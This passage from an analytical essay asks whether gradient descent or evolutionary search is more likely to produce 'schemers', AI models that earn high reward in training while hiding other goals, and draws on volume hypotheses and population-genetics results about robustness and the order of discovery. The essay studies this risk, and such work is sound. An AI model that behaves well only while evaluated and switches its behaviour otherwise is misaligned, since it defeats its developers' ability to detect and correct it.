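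They find a weaker version, the basin volume hypothesis, more realistic. Under this hypothesis, the chance of ending up in a particular low-loss region is proportional to that region's prior probability, regardless of how the search behaves inside it. This would be enough to compare schemers with other high-reward models if the two were in separate regions, but one region can contain both. In the two-weight example, a single connected valley contains all three functions, so the basin volume hypothesis doesn't predict which of them the search will find.

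Scherlis and Belrose also estimate these volumes. Starting from a trained network, they move through weight space in many random directions, record how far they can go before the outputs change noticeably, and combine the distances into a volume. For Pythia 31M, a very small language model, they estimate that a random draw has a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in this region. Finding such a model by drawing weights at random is infeasible, so direct tests of the hypothesis use tiny problems.

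The same method gives some evidence that badly generalising networks have small volumes. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to fit its training data while doing badly on a separate set of images. It ended up with a smaller volume than a normally trained network, but its volume was larger for much of training and became smaller only after about 30,000 steps. They don't know how close their estimates are to the true values. They hope that such estimates might eventually help to detect scheming, but the counting argument is about the total volume of each class, and schemers could have a larger total than saints if there were enough of them, even if each had a smaller volume.

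### A ceiling on the probability of complex functions

The simplicity argument needs simple functions to have large volumes. Valle Pérez and colleagues begin with a general result about maps from inputs to outputs. If one picks the inputs at random, the probability of getting output x satisfies

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b)

where K(x) is an approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and a and b depend on the map but not on x. With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling, so a function that takes 20 more bits to describe has a ceiling about a million times lower. The result requires the map to be much simpler than its outputs and to send many inputs to the same output. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the parameter-function map meets these conditions, with weight settings as the inputs and functions as the outputs.

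This result is a version of the Levin bound, which Carlsmith suspected of having little content. The derivation of such a bound shows why. For any probability distribution over functions, one can give the more probable functions shorter codewords, so that a function with probability 1/8 gets about 3 bits and one with probability 1/1024 gets about 10. Stating the distribution and then the codeword describes a function f in log₂(1/P(f)) bits plus a constant. The shortest description, whose length is K(f), can't be longer than that, so P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant). Nothing in the derivation is specific to neural networks. The probable functions seem to count as simple just because they are probable, which is what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity.

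The condition that the map must be simple answers part of this objection. If the distribution takes few bits to state, the constant is small, and a probable function must have a short description in a language chosen without the network in mind. Even then, the bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability. The seven-input network has 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and none takes much more than 128 bits to describe, so a map that gave them all the same probability would satisfy the bound without favouring simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't prove that a map is biased. It only describes the form that any bias would take.

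They therefore looked for the bias directly by drawing up to ten billion weight settings for the seven-input network and counting how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally probable, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats. Instead, the probability of the r-th most common function was about 1/(89r), so the most common one made up about 1% of the draws. Extended to all 2¹²⁸ functions, this formula implies probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, though the sample covers only the top of that range.

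The measure of complexity was Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns in a function's string of 128 outputs. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Probability also correlated with the length of the shortest logical formula for the function and with how sensitive the output was to changes in the input. None of these measures is defined in terms of volume, so the correlation was not guaranteed. Carlsmith considers this kind of evidence more substantive than the bound.

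The bias towards simplicity disappears with some architectures. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many kinds of network and measured how complex the resulting functions were, for example by how rapidly the output varied across the input space. Networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, almost always computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With other units, such as tanh or sine, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Two standard components, layer normalisation and residual connections, made networks less prone to this increase.

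Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards either slow or rapid variation. With random weights, its outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent could still train it, but the trained network was practically useless, presumably because it had no bias towards patterns that continue beyond the training data. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, did produce simple sequences with random weights, and the researchers could raise or lower the complexity by changing the design. Whether training favours simple functions therefore depends partly on the choice of architecture, and this would be equally true if evolution did the training.

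These experiments measure the complexity of a table of outputs, whereas the simplicity argument is about the length of a goal, or of a pointer to one, inside a network that already has a model of the world. Carlsmith's 50-bit advantage would be decisive if each extra bit in the pointer halved the volume of weight space occupied by networks that pursue the goal, but no experiment on random networks has tested that.

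### Gradient descent against random draws

Gradient descent doesn't necessarily find functions in proportion to their volumes in weight space, even if those volumes differ enormously. In the two-weight network from earlier, suppose the starting weights are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Gradient descent preserves the difference between the weights, so if they start no more than 0.5 apart, it ends at a network that picks up only gold coins. This happens 75% of the time, whereas sampling from the posterior gives such a network 53% of the time. The chance that gradient descent finds a function depends on how many starting points lead to it, which can be more or less than the function's own share of weight space.

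Mingard and colleagues compared the two probabilities in a much larger network, with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs each. They trained it to tell even digits from odd using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They repeated the training from a million random starting points and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 new images, treating each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns of labels as a function. For the posterior, they took a million samples from a mathematical approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

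The two methods agreed closely. SGD mislabelled 1.88% of the new images on average, and the posterior samples mislabelled 1.61%. The methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of SGD's results and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The probabilities that the two methods gave these functions were usually within a factor of ten, even though the average function that fits the training data has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler to a first approximation, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as the batch size and the variant of SGD.

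As evidence about scheming, the result has two limitations besides the infinite-width approximation. First, a function here means the labels a network gives to 100 ordinary test images, so two networks that agree on those images but differ on some rare kind of input would count as the same function. A saint and a schemer could be such a pair. Second, 2.3% of SGD's results never appeared among the million posterior samples. This discrepancy is small when comparing average accuracy, but it matters if the worry is about an unusual kind of model.

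*Guess and check* also allows random draws to be compared with gradient descent, without the approximation. It draws weights from the prior until a setting fits all the training data, which samples from the posterior exactly. An early study by Chiang and colleagues found that networks sampled this way generalised about as well as those trained by SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the match to poorly chosen starting weights for SGD.

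They used each method to produce 2,000 small image classifiers that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights from the earlier study, the classifiers from SGD got 83.6% of new images right and those from guess and check got 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while that of guess and check hardly changed. In these networks, scaling a whole layer up or down doesn't alter any classification, so the size of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, but it does affect SGD. If the weights start out large, the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network fits the data, the slopes flatten, and learning nearly stops while the boundary between the two digits is still close to some of the training images. If the weights start out smaller, SGD keeps moving the boundary further away.

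Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but width mostly didn't affect guess and check. Peleg and Hein take this as clear evidence that SGD adds a bias of its own. Greater depth worsened generalisation by similar amounts under both methods, so they attribute that effect to the architecture. In this setting, then, SGD finds the functions that generalise best even though they take up only a small part of the fitting volume.

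### Width, depth and the amount of data

Peleg and Hein could use only very small training sets, because the number of guesses that guess and check needs grows exponentially with the number of examples. A function that labels images at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of fitting 16 of them and about a 1 in 4 billion chance of fitting 32. Mathematical proofs don't have this problem, but they require simpler networks.

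In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study networks that learn a matrix as the product of several weight matrices. The network is trained on a limited number of measurements of the true matrix and has to get the unmeasured parts right as well. For a family of activation functions that includes tanh, they prove that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. In a very wide network, the entries of the product behave like independent random numbers, so a draw that matches the measured parts is no more likely than any other draw to match the rest. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent succeeds in one such case, with two layers and no activation function. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proof that guess and check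 can be worse than gradient descent.

Depth had the opposite effect from width. If the true matrix has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of the same row, then guess and check approaches perfect generalisation as the number of layers grows. The product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, so almost any deep network that fits the measurements also gets the rest of the matrix right. In experiments on five-by-five matrices with 15 measurements, guess and check improved with depth and got worse with width. Gradient descent did well throughout, though less so with one of the three activation functions tested.

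Peleg and Hein found that depth hurt, while Alexander and colleagues found that it helped. These findings are compatible because extra layers change which functions have large volumes, and that change is useful only if it suits the task. For example, a preference for rank-one matrices helps only when the answer has rank one. For scheming, too, extra depth helps only if it gives more volume to the kind of function the developers want.

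The amount of training data may explain more of the conflict. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, whereas a study by Yang and colleagues that supported the hypothesis used far more. Pakman and colleagues tested the range in between with image classifiers of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They used a random walk through weight space that steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often, instead of drawing weights at random until some fit the data. From the record of its visits, they estimated how many weight settings give each combination.

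They compared the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit the training data perfectly with the accuracy that gradient-based training reached, using 30, 300 and 600 training images. Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes how, under the volume hypothesis, more data could have this effect by changing the loss landscape and therefore which solutions take up the most volume. Six hundred images is a tiny training set by modern standards, so it is a guess that the trend continues in larger ones.

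*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives some theoretical support for that guess. It proves that a learner that picks weights uniformly at random from all those that fit the data, with no preference for simple solutions, will generalise if a much smaller network could explain the data. The proof copies the small network into part of the large one and gives every spare neuron a strongly negative bias, so that it always outputs zero. The weights leading out of the spare neurons then have no effect and can take any value. Each small network that explains the data therefore corresponds to a huge volume of large ones that do the same, and with enough data this volume exceeds that of all the networks that fit the data but generalise badly.

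If the small network has width w and depth d, the large one has width W and depth D, and there are n training examples, the error is at most about w × d × W × D / n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has around nine million weights. The bound weakens as W increases, so for a fixed amount of data it becomes useless once the network is wide enough. This is consistent with what Alexander and colleagues proved about width. Madhow and Wang also show that the result holds when some training labels are wrong, though with a larger error.

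Madhow and Wang describe their learner as unrealistic, and chose it to isolate what the architecture contributes. Their guarantee also covers only new examples of the same kind as the training data, so a schemer that behaves well on all such examples satisfies it just as a saint does. If the volume argument extends to this case, it should favour whichever of the two fits into the smaller network, a question the simplicity argument already left unresolved.

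### Replacing gradient descent with evolution

To the extent that the parameter-function map determines what training finds, switching from gradient descent to evolution should change little. The map depends on the architecture, so if the architecture, prior and reward stay the same, schemers take up the same share of the high-reward volume. The larger that share, the more likely either method would be to produce a schemer.

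Some gradient methods may even depend on volume less than evolution does. Scherlis and Belrose discuss natural gradient descent, which measures step size by how much the function changes instead of how much the weights change. They suggest that this partly undoes the advantage simple functions get from the map, and that it may explain why several popular variants of SGD generalise somewhat worse. A genetic algorithm that adds the same amount of noise to every weight takes its steps in weight space, so it doesn't undo the advantage in this way.

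Evolution may lack whatever bias gradient descent itself adds. The best-documented example is the tendency Peleg and Hein observed for SGD to move decision boundaries away from the training examples. Belrose and Pope's case against schemers relied partly on a similar preference for smooth functions. If some of that smoothness comes from gradient descent rather than the architecture, a network found by evolution could more easily have the abrupt switch in behaviour that a schemer needs. That would remove one reason for doubting that training produces schemers. But if gradient descent adds a stronger preference for simple functions, and schemers turn out to be simple, evolution could be less likely than gradient descent to produce them.

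The experiments can't show which of these is right, because they score networks on ordinary test data, where saints and schemers give the same answers. They suggest that the optimiser matters most for wide networks with little training data. Large language models are very wide but also train on enormous amounts of data, so it is unclear how much the optimiser matters for them. Moreover, in fine-tuning, the search starts from weights that gradient descent has already trained.

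Evolution lacks gradient descent's bias, but it still differs from guess and check because a genetic algorithm's candidates descend from earlier survivors rather than being drawn independently from the prior. Whether the population comes to occupy weight space in proportion to volume depends on how mutation and selection move it.

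## What a population settles on in the long run

If mutations are rare enough, a population is almost always uniform, because each mutant's descendants either take over or die out before the next mutant appears. The population then behaves like a single point that jumps from genotype to genotype, and one can calculate the long-run fraction of time it spends at each. If evolution samples by volume, the population should spend 90% of its time in a class that contains 90% of the equally fit genotypes.

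A jump needs a mutation and then a takeover. In the Moran model, in which one individual at a time leaves an offspring that replaces another, a single mutant takes over a population of size N with probability

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

where r is the mutant's fitness divided by the fitness of the others. (If r is exactly 1, the probability is 1/N.) In a population of 1,001, a mutant with a 1% advantage takes over about 1% of the time, roughly ten times as often as a neutral one. The opposite jump, from the fitter genotype back to the less fit one, succeeds about once in 2.1 million attempts. The ratio of the two probabilities is r^(N−1), which here is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000.

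In the long run, jumps that raise fitness and jumps that lower it become equally frequent, as Sella and Hirsh (2005) showed in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*. If mutations in both directions are equally common, that can happen only if the population spends 21,000 times as long at the fitter genotype. Sella and Hirsh derived the resulting distribution for the Moran model. Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, extended it to a wide class of models. The probability of finding the population at genotype g is

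P(g) = P₀(g) × f(g)^ν / Z

Here f(g) is the fitness of g, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. P₀(g) is the probability of finding the population at g if every genotype were equally fit, so that only mutation and chance moved it. The exponent ν grows with the population size N. It equals N − 1 in the Moran model and about 2(N − 1) in the Wright–Fisher model, which replaces the whole generation at once, as a genetic algorithm does.

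This is close to what the volume hypothesis claims. If fitness is exp(−L), where L is a loss, the formula becomes P₀(g) × exp(−νL). The strong version of the hypothesis has the same form, with P₀ as the prior and the loss multiplied by ν. So a population with rare mutations, unlike ordinary SGD, eventually samples from a posterior. But the prior comes from the mutation process, not from the distribution of starting weights, which no longer matters at equilibrium.

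### How much fitness a majority is worth

If mutation favours no genotype over any other, P₀ is the same for all genotypes, and a class of n genotypes that each have fitness f has a probability proportional to n × f^ν. *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution and the population size dependence* expresses the factor n as an entropy, the logarithm of the number of sequences that produce a trait. This entropy biases evolution towards traits that more sequences produce.

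Suppose the exponent is 1,000 and one class has 100 times as many genotypes as another. If the two classes are equally fit, the odds are 100:1 in favour of the larger one, as a count would suggest. If the smaller class is 0.1% fitter, the odds fall to 37:1. An advantage of 0.46% makes the odds even, and an advantage of 1% makes them about 210:1 in favour of the smaller class. An advantage of about 7.2% would cancel even Carlsmith's made-up ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1.

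As a rule of thumb, if one class has R times as many genotypes as another, a fitness advantage of ln(R)/ν makes the smaller class equally likely. The exponent ν grows with population size, so a larger population needs a smaller advantage to offset the same majority. With an exponent of 10, a 1% advantage for the smaller class would only reduce the odds against it from 100:1 to about 90:1. Very small populations therefore settle on each class roughly in proportion to its number of genotypes, while large populations do so only among genotypes with almost equal fitness.

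The strict counting argument therefore needs a narrower description of the models it counts than "high reward". If thinking about when to behave reduces schemers' offspring by 1%, they lose even if they outnumber other models 100 to 1. They could also win from a small minority if understanding the reward process makes them slightly better at earning reward. The number of schemers decides the outcome only if the fitness difference is smaller than about ln(R)/ν.

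A genetic algorithm that breeds only from its top scorers can turn a tiny difference in reward into a large difference in fitness. If the scores are exact, a mutant that beats an otherwise uniform population by a thousandth of a point always becomes a parent, and one that falls short by the same amount never does. The number of networks of each kind then matters only among networks with identical rewards. If the scores are noisy, networks with similar rewards have similar chances of becoming parents.

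The formula also assumes that fitnesses stay fixed. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* points out that population size can stand in for the strength of selection only in a constant environment. If developers keep changing the training tasks, fitnesses will keep changing too, and the population may never settle.

### Numbers just below the top

Most genotypes in a class will be less fit than its best member, so besides comparing the best schemer with the best saint, we need to know how quickly the number of genotypes grows as fitness falls below the maximum. Kinney (2026), in *Mount Fuji's stubby peak*, studied this for the simplest kind of fitness landscape, in which each position in a sequence adds its own contribution to log fitness. In that landscape, the number of genotypes rises very steeply just below the maximum and more slowly as fitness falls further.

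A population at equilibrium therefore stays a little below the maximum fitness, where the growing number of genotypes balances the falling fitness. In Kinney's basic case, with two possible letters at each position, the typical shortfall is proportional to 1/ν², so doubling the population cuts it to a quarter. A neural network's weights interact far too much for this law to apply directly, but the trade-off is general. A population can still settle on a class with a slightly lower maximum fitness if that class has many more members near its maximum.

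When networks are large, useless ones could outnumber good ones by enough to outweigh selection. Suppose that mutation alone would spread a population over the prior that Scherlis and Belrose used for Pythia 31M, which gives the region around the trained network a probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000. Suppose also that a ruined network is half as fit as the trained one. The exponent on fitness would then have to be about 1.2 billion for the population to spend as much time in that region as among ruined networks. The real requirement is lower, because the estimate covers only one region and there are many other good networks. Still, with a population of a thousand, the equilibrium could easily consist of useless networks.

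Genetic algorithms presumably avoid this because a cutoff gives ruined networks no offspring, a much larger difference than a factor of two, and because the search stops long before equilibrium.

### Populations that stay varied

The formula holds only if mutations are very rare. Manhart and colleagues cite a condition under which a population of N stays nearly uniform if each offspring has at most about a 1/(N ln N) chance of carrying a mutation. For a population of 1,000, that is about one mutant in 6,900 births, or one every seven generations. In the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues, every new network except the copied champion is a mutant. Their population never becomes uniform, so its long-run behaviour needs a different theory.

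That theory concerns a neutral set, a group of equally fit genotypes connected by single mutations. (Biologists call it a neutral network, which is unrelated to neural networks.) Some genotypes in the set have many neighbours that are also in it, while others sit at its edge, where most mutations reduce fitness. A genotype's mutational robustness is the chance that a mutation leaves its fitness unchanged. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness by whether the phenotype stays the same, but the fitness version is more useful for scheming, because a mutation that turns a saint into an equally rewarded schemer changes the phenotype but not the fitness.

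van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, worked out how a population spreads over such a set if every genotype outside it is much less fit. A very small population wanders like a "blind ant". At each step, the ant picks a neighbouring genotype at random and moves there if it belongs to the set, but otherwise stays put. In the long run it spends equal time at every genotype in the set, which is sampling by volume.

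In a large population, many lineages compete at once. A lineage in a well-connected part of the set loses fewer offspring to harmful mutations than one at the edge, and its offspring are likely to be in well-connected places too. The population therefore gathers where mutations do least harm, even though all genotypes in the set are equally fit.

The *spectral radius* of the set measures the size of this effect. It is the largest eigenvalue of the set's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of genotypes one mutation apart and a 0 for all other pairs. It is also the average factor by which the number of possible routes through the set grows with each extra step. van Nimwegen and colleagues found that the average number of neutral neighbours per individual in a large population equals the spectral radius.

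Three genotypes in a row show the effect. The middle one has two neutral neighbours and the ends have one each, so the average number of neutral neighbours over the set is 1.33. The spectral radius is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. A large population settles with 41% of its members in the middle and 29% at each end, which raises its average to 1.41.

To test the theory, van Nimwegen and colleagues simulated RNA molecules of 18 bases, which replicated well only if they folded into a particular shape. The neutral set contained 51,028 sequences. On average, 12.0 of the 54 possible single mutations to a sequence kept the shape, with a range from 1 to 24. The spectral radius was 15.7. In large populations, the average number of neutral neighbours rose or fell to about 15.7, whether the simulation started from a sequence with 5 neutral neighbours or one with 24.

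The result depended on N × μ, where N is the population size and μ is the chance that an offspring carries a mutation. When this product was below 1, the average stayed near 12.0, as sampling by volume predicts. It then rose gradually and levelled off at 15.7 once the product reached about 500. A genetic algorithm with a population of a thousand, in which nearly every offspring is a mutant, has a product of almost 1,000, so sampling by volume is a poor default assumption for it. It may still not reach the large-population limit, because the figure of 500 came from one small set of RNA sequences and a strict cutoff for parents reduces variety.

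### A ring of six and a linked four

Two separate neutral sets illustrate the difference between volume and robustness. In the first, six genotypes form a ring, so each has two neutral neighbours. In the second, each of four genotypes can mutate into any of the other three. All ten genotypes are equally fit. Each has five possible mutations, and any mutation that leaves its set is lethal.

The ring has 60% of the genotypes, so sampling by volume gives it odds of 60:40. To find out what a large population does, one can use the growth rate that Blundell, Gallagher and Fink (2012) give in *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones by reaching their top growth rate*:

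growth factor = fitness × (1 − mutation rate × (1 − robustness))

Robustness is 2/5 in the ring and 3/5 in the linked four. If one offspring in ten carries a mutation and fitness is 1, the growth factors are

- ring of six: 1 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.94
- linked four: 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96

The growth factors per generation are 0.96 for the linked four and 0.94 for the ring. Both are below 1 because they leave out the births that keep the total population constant. The linked four gain on the ring by a factor of 0.96/0.94, or about 1.021, in each generation, and by a factor of about 67 over 200 generations. A population that starts 60:40 in favor of the ring ends up about 45:1 in favor of the linked four.

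The ring would need to be about 2.1% fitter to keep its share. Blundell and colleagues derive a general formula for how much extra fitness offsets lower robustness, and the amount rises with the mutation rate. At low mutation rates the fitter set wins, but at high ones the more robust set can win despite lower fitness, which biologists call "survival of the flattest". If every offspring carried a mutation, as in the algorithm of Such and colleagues, the growth factors would be 0.4 for the ring and 0.6 for the linked four. After ten generations, the linked four would have overturned the same majority and would lead by 38:1.

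A small population with rare mutations would stay in whichever set it started in, because every exit is lethal. If the exits were only very harmful, it would eventually cross between the sets. In the long run it would spend 60% of its time in the ring and 40% in the linked four, ignoring the small share at harmful genotypes. The same ten genotypes can therefore lead to opposite outcomes, depending on the population's size and variety.

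In both sets, all the genotypes have equally many neutral neighbours, so the growth factors apply from the first generation. Sets in which the number of neutral neighbours varies lose extra members while the population is still moving away from their edges. Blundell and colleagues measure this early loss with a number between 0 and 1, called regularity, which multiplies the eventual population size. Two of their examples have regularities of 0.25 and 0.70. If a set with a growth factor of 0.96 had a regularity of 0.25, and a set with a growth factor of 0.94 had a regularity of 0.70, the set with the lower growth factor would have the larger population for about 49 generations.

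In weight space, larger high-reward regions are often more robust, because networks in them have more room to change at random without losing reward. But a long, thin region can have a large volume even though every network in it is close to an edge, where small changes can lower its reward. If schemers occupy such regions, a count of high-reward schemers would overstate their share of a large population, even if the count is weighted by volume. It would understate their share if small changes to a schemer's weights tend to leave its good behaviour intact.

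### Exceptions to the robustness rule

Later papers often cite the 1999 result as showing that populations generally move to well-connected regions. Altenberg (2015), in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, found that nobody had proved this, and proved it under three conditions. Mutation must be symmetric, so that going from one genotype to another is as likely as going back. Genotypes outside the set must have zero fitness, and those inside must differ in robustness. Asymmetric mutation can keep pushing the population towards fragile genotypes, and can leave it less robust than the average of the set.

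How common a genotype becomes in the long run depends on its distance from harmful genotypes as well as its number of neutral neighbours. Altenberg considers a gene that can have between 1 and 64 copies, where each mutation adds or removes one copy and only one end of the range is lethal. For 62 of the 63 viable genotypes, no single mutation is harmful. Yet the frequencies of these 62 at equilibrium differ by a factor of 20, and rise with distance from the lethal end.

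How much robustness evolves also depends on the size of the mutations. In what biologists call "house of cards" mutation, a mutant's genotype does not depend on its parent's. Altenberg shows that hardly any robustness can evolve this way, because a well-connected parent passes no benefit on to its mutant offspring. Adding enough noise to a network's weights to wipe out what the parent learned has a similar effect. With small noise, the offspring stay close to the parent and robustness can build up.

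van Nimwegen and colleagues also found that the tendency to gather in robust places did not depend on the mutation rate. Altenberg traces this to their use of only two fitness values, one inside the set and one outside. Reward in machine learning usually has many values. With a range of fitnesses, he shows, a higher mutation rate makes robustness count for more, at least if each offspring has at most one mutation.

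Altenberg's broadest doubt is that the theory assumes an infinite population, when the space of possible genomes is far larger than any real population. The space of settings for four million weights is larger still, and a thousand networks cannot spread over it in the proportions the theory predicts. Szöllősi and Derényi (2008), in *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness*, suggest that part of the theory still holds. A finite population reaches a balance within its own neighbourhood long before it explores the whole neutral set, so the local shape of the set determines how robust the population becomes. The spectral radius of that neighbourhood is therefore more informative than that of everything the population might eventually reach.

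Szöllősi and Derényi mainly studied recombination, the biologists' term for crossover. They generated random neutral sets of 200 genotypes and calculated how a very large population would spread over them. With mutation alone, individuals had on average about 1.7 times as many neutral neighbours as a typical genotype in the set. With recombination at ten times the rate of mutation, the ratio rose to between 2.6 and 3.1, depending on how they built the sets. Offspring fall between their two parents, so recombination pulls a population inwards from the edges of the set. The effect also appeared in simulations of finite populations when N × μ was above 1.

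Recombination may also favour neural networks that resemble the rest of the population. If two equivalent networks have their neurons in a different order, mixing their weights would usually produce a network that works badly. A typical network would therefore have more viable offspring than an equally good but unusual one. The algorithm of Such and colleagues doesn't use recombination, so neither effect applies to it.

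### Weights without limits

All these results assume that a long-run distribution exists. Manhart and colleagues can guarantee one because their set of genotypes is finite and mutation can lead from any genotype to any other. Neural network weights are continuous and usually have no upper or lower limit. If mutation adds Gaussian noise to a weight in every generation and nothing counteracts the noise, the weight follows a random walk, and its typical distance from the start grows without limit, as the square root of time. Then there is no P₀, because a uniform distribution over an infinite space would give every finite region a probability of zero.

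Selection counteracts drift only when the drift lowers reward. In the two-weight network, selection keeps the sum of the weights close to 1 but has no effect on the difference between them. Suppose a line of descent starts at (0.5, 0.5), and each generation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight. The network picks up only gold coins when the two weights are within 0.5 of each other. The chance of this is about 9% after 1,000 generations and about 3% after 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. The remaining probability is split evenly between networks that take anything gold and networks that take any coin.

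Larger networks have similar directions in which weights can drift freely. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights into a neuron, including its bias, and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. The largest number a computer can store limits this drift in principle, but a random walk with small steps would never get near that limit in a realistic training run.

There are two simple ways to create an equilibrium. One is to reject any mutation that takes a weight outside a fixed range. A single line of descent then behaves like the blind ant, and the time it spends in each region within that range is proportional to the region's volume. For weights between 0 and 1, "gold coins only" gets the same 53% share as under the earlier uniform prior, and for weights between −2 and 2 it gets the 17%.

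The other way is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero in each generation. Shrinkage grows with the size of the weight, so at some point it balances the noise, and mutation alone then settles on a bell curve. If each generation shrinks the weights by 1%, the difference between the two weights has a long-run standard deviation of about 1, and the network picks up only gold coins about 38% of the time. With a shrinkage of 0.1%, that falls to about 13%. (Both figures assume that selection still holds the sum near 1.)

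None of these four percentages is more correct than the others. Reward is the same in every case, and the developer's choice of limits or decay determines how much of the high-reward region each function occupies. The share of weight space that leads to scheming would also depend on these choices, so anyone making a counting argument about evolved networks has to specify the mutation process as well as the architecture.

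## Which solutions evolution finds first

The equilibrium weights describe a population that has had time to visit every genotype many times. Real searches stop much sooner. Such and colleagues scored fewer than two million networks in their longest Atari run, which searched a space with over four million dimensions. Developers also tend to stop once reward is high enough, so a search may end at the first good solution it finds, even if a longer search would have moved to a different one. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, studied how much the order of discovery matters in evolving populations.

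### Waiting for a phenotype to appear

Schaper and Louis start with a population whose members all have the same phenotype, q. Each generation produces M mutants, and each mutant has a probability φ of showing some particular new phenotype, p. (They average φ over all the genotypes that encode q.) The population then produces M × φ individuals with the new phenotype per generation, so p first appears after an average of

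waiting time = 1 / (M × φ)

generations. To a first approximation, φ equals the frequency of p, meaning the share of all genotypes that encode it. This is nearly exact if the map scatters phenotypes over genotypes at random, and rougher in realistic maps.

With 100 mutants per generation, a phenotype with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 appears after about 10 generations, and one with a frequency of 1 in 100 million appears after about a million. If the population stayed where it was for a run of 5,000 generations, mutation would produce the common phenotype about 500 times and would have a 0.5% chance of producing the rare one. The size of the rare phenotype's fitness advantage over q doesn't affect that chance, because selection can only act on what mutation has already produced. If developers change the training tasks every few thousand generations, the rare phenotype may lose its advantage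 before it appears.

A larger population finds new phenotypes faster only if its members differ. When mutations are so rare that nearly all members share a genotype, they can reach only the same set of genotypes by a single mutation. Schaper and Louis show that beyond a certain population size, extra members then hardly reduce the time taken to find a new phenotype. The population has to drift to a different genotype before mutation can produce new phenotypes. This is less of a problem for a genetic algorithm in which every new network is a mutant.

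Schaper and Louis ran a realistic test with RNA molecules of 20 bases, whose roughly 1.1 trillion sequences fold into 11,219 shapes. They started a population of 100 at one of the most common shapes, from which single mutations can reach about 8,600 others, and simulated two billion generations. The most frequent shapes appeared within about a thousand generations. By the end, more than 42% of the reachable shapes had not appeared, and Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take over ten trillion generations.

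The local probability φ predicted the order of discovery well, although discovery took longer than the simple theory implies. Similar sequences have similar neighbours, so each step of drift brings few new shapes within reach. Overall frequency was a less reliable guide than φ. About 2,600 of the other shapes, including a few that are common among RNA sequences as a whole, could not be reached from the starting shape by a single mutation.

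### Common but less fit

In another experiment, Schaper and Louis used RNA of 12 bases, with two shapes fitter than the starting one. Mutation produced one shape 6.7% of the time and the other 0.15% of the time, and no single mutation turned either into the other. They gave the common shape a fitness advantage of 0.2% over the starting shape and tried various larger advantages for the rare one. In a population of 1,000, the common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter. They call this the arrival of the frequent.

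In this type of model, a single mutant with a small advantage s has a probability of about 2s of taking over a large population. If the rare shape has an advantage of 2% and the common shape 0.2%, each rare mutant has about a 4% chance of taking over and each common mutant about 0.4%. But common mutants appear 45 times as often, so the common shape is about 4.5 times as likely to take over first. The rare shape would need an advantage of roughly 9% to make the odds even.

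The equilibrium formula gives the opposite result because it raises fitness to a large power. With a population of 1,000, it favours the rare shape by more than a trillion to one, even if the common shape has 45 times as many sequences. In a race to take over first, fitness only changes each mutant's chance of success, which is roughly proportional to its advantage.

Schaper and Louis describe two further effects that help the common shape. When mutations are rare, the population stays at one genotype for a long time. If the common shape is a single mutation away, it appears repeatedly in quick succession and gets many chances to take over. At high mutation rates, the rare shape appears regularly, but more of its offspring lose the shape because it is less robust to mutation.

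A genetic algorithm can make the order of arrival even more important. Suppose that the top 20 of 1,000 networks become parents and that scores are exact. A mutant that outscores every other network by any margin then leaves about 50 offspring. If most of them keep its score, they fill all 20 parent places in the next generation, so the first improvement to arrive takes over almost at once. With the RNA frequencies, the odds in favour of the common type would rise from 4.5:1 to about 45:1.

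Frequency also matters when a new phenotype is only as fit as the old one. A neutral mutant takes over a population of N with probability 1/N, but the population produces N times as many mutants as a single line of descent would. These factors cancel, so neutral phenotypes replace the old one at rates proportional to how often mutation produces them. This case applies to a saint and a schemer that earn identical rewards.

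If the search stops early, its result depends less on the totals in the strict counting argument than on how often mutation turns the current population into schemers rather than something else that scores well. Schemers could win despite a slightly lower maximum reward if mutation produces them often. They could also never appear, despite making up most of the high-reward volume, if reaching one takes several unlikely changes that bring no reward on their own.

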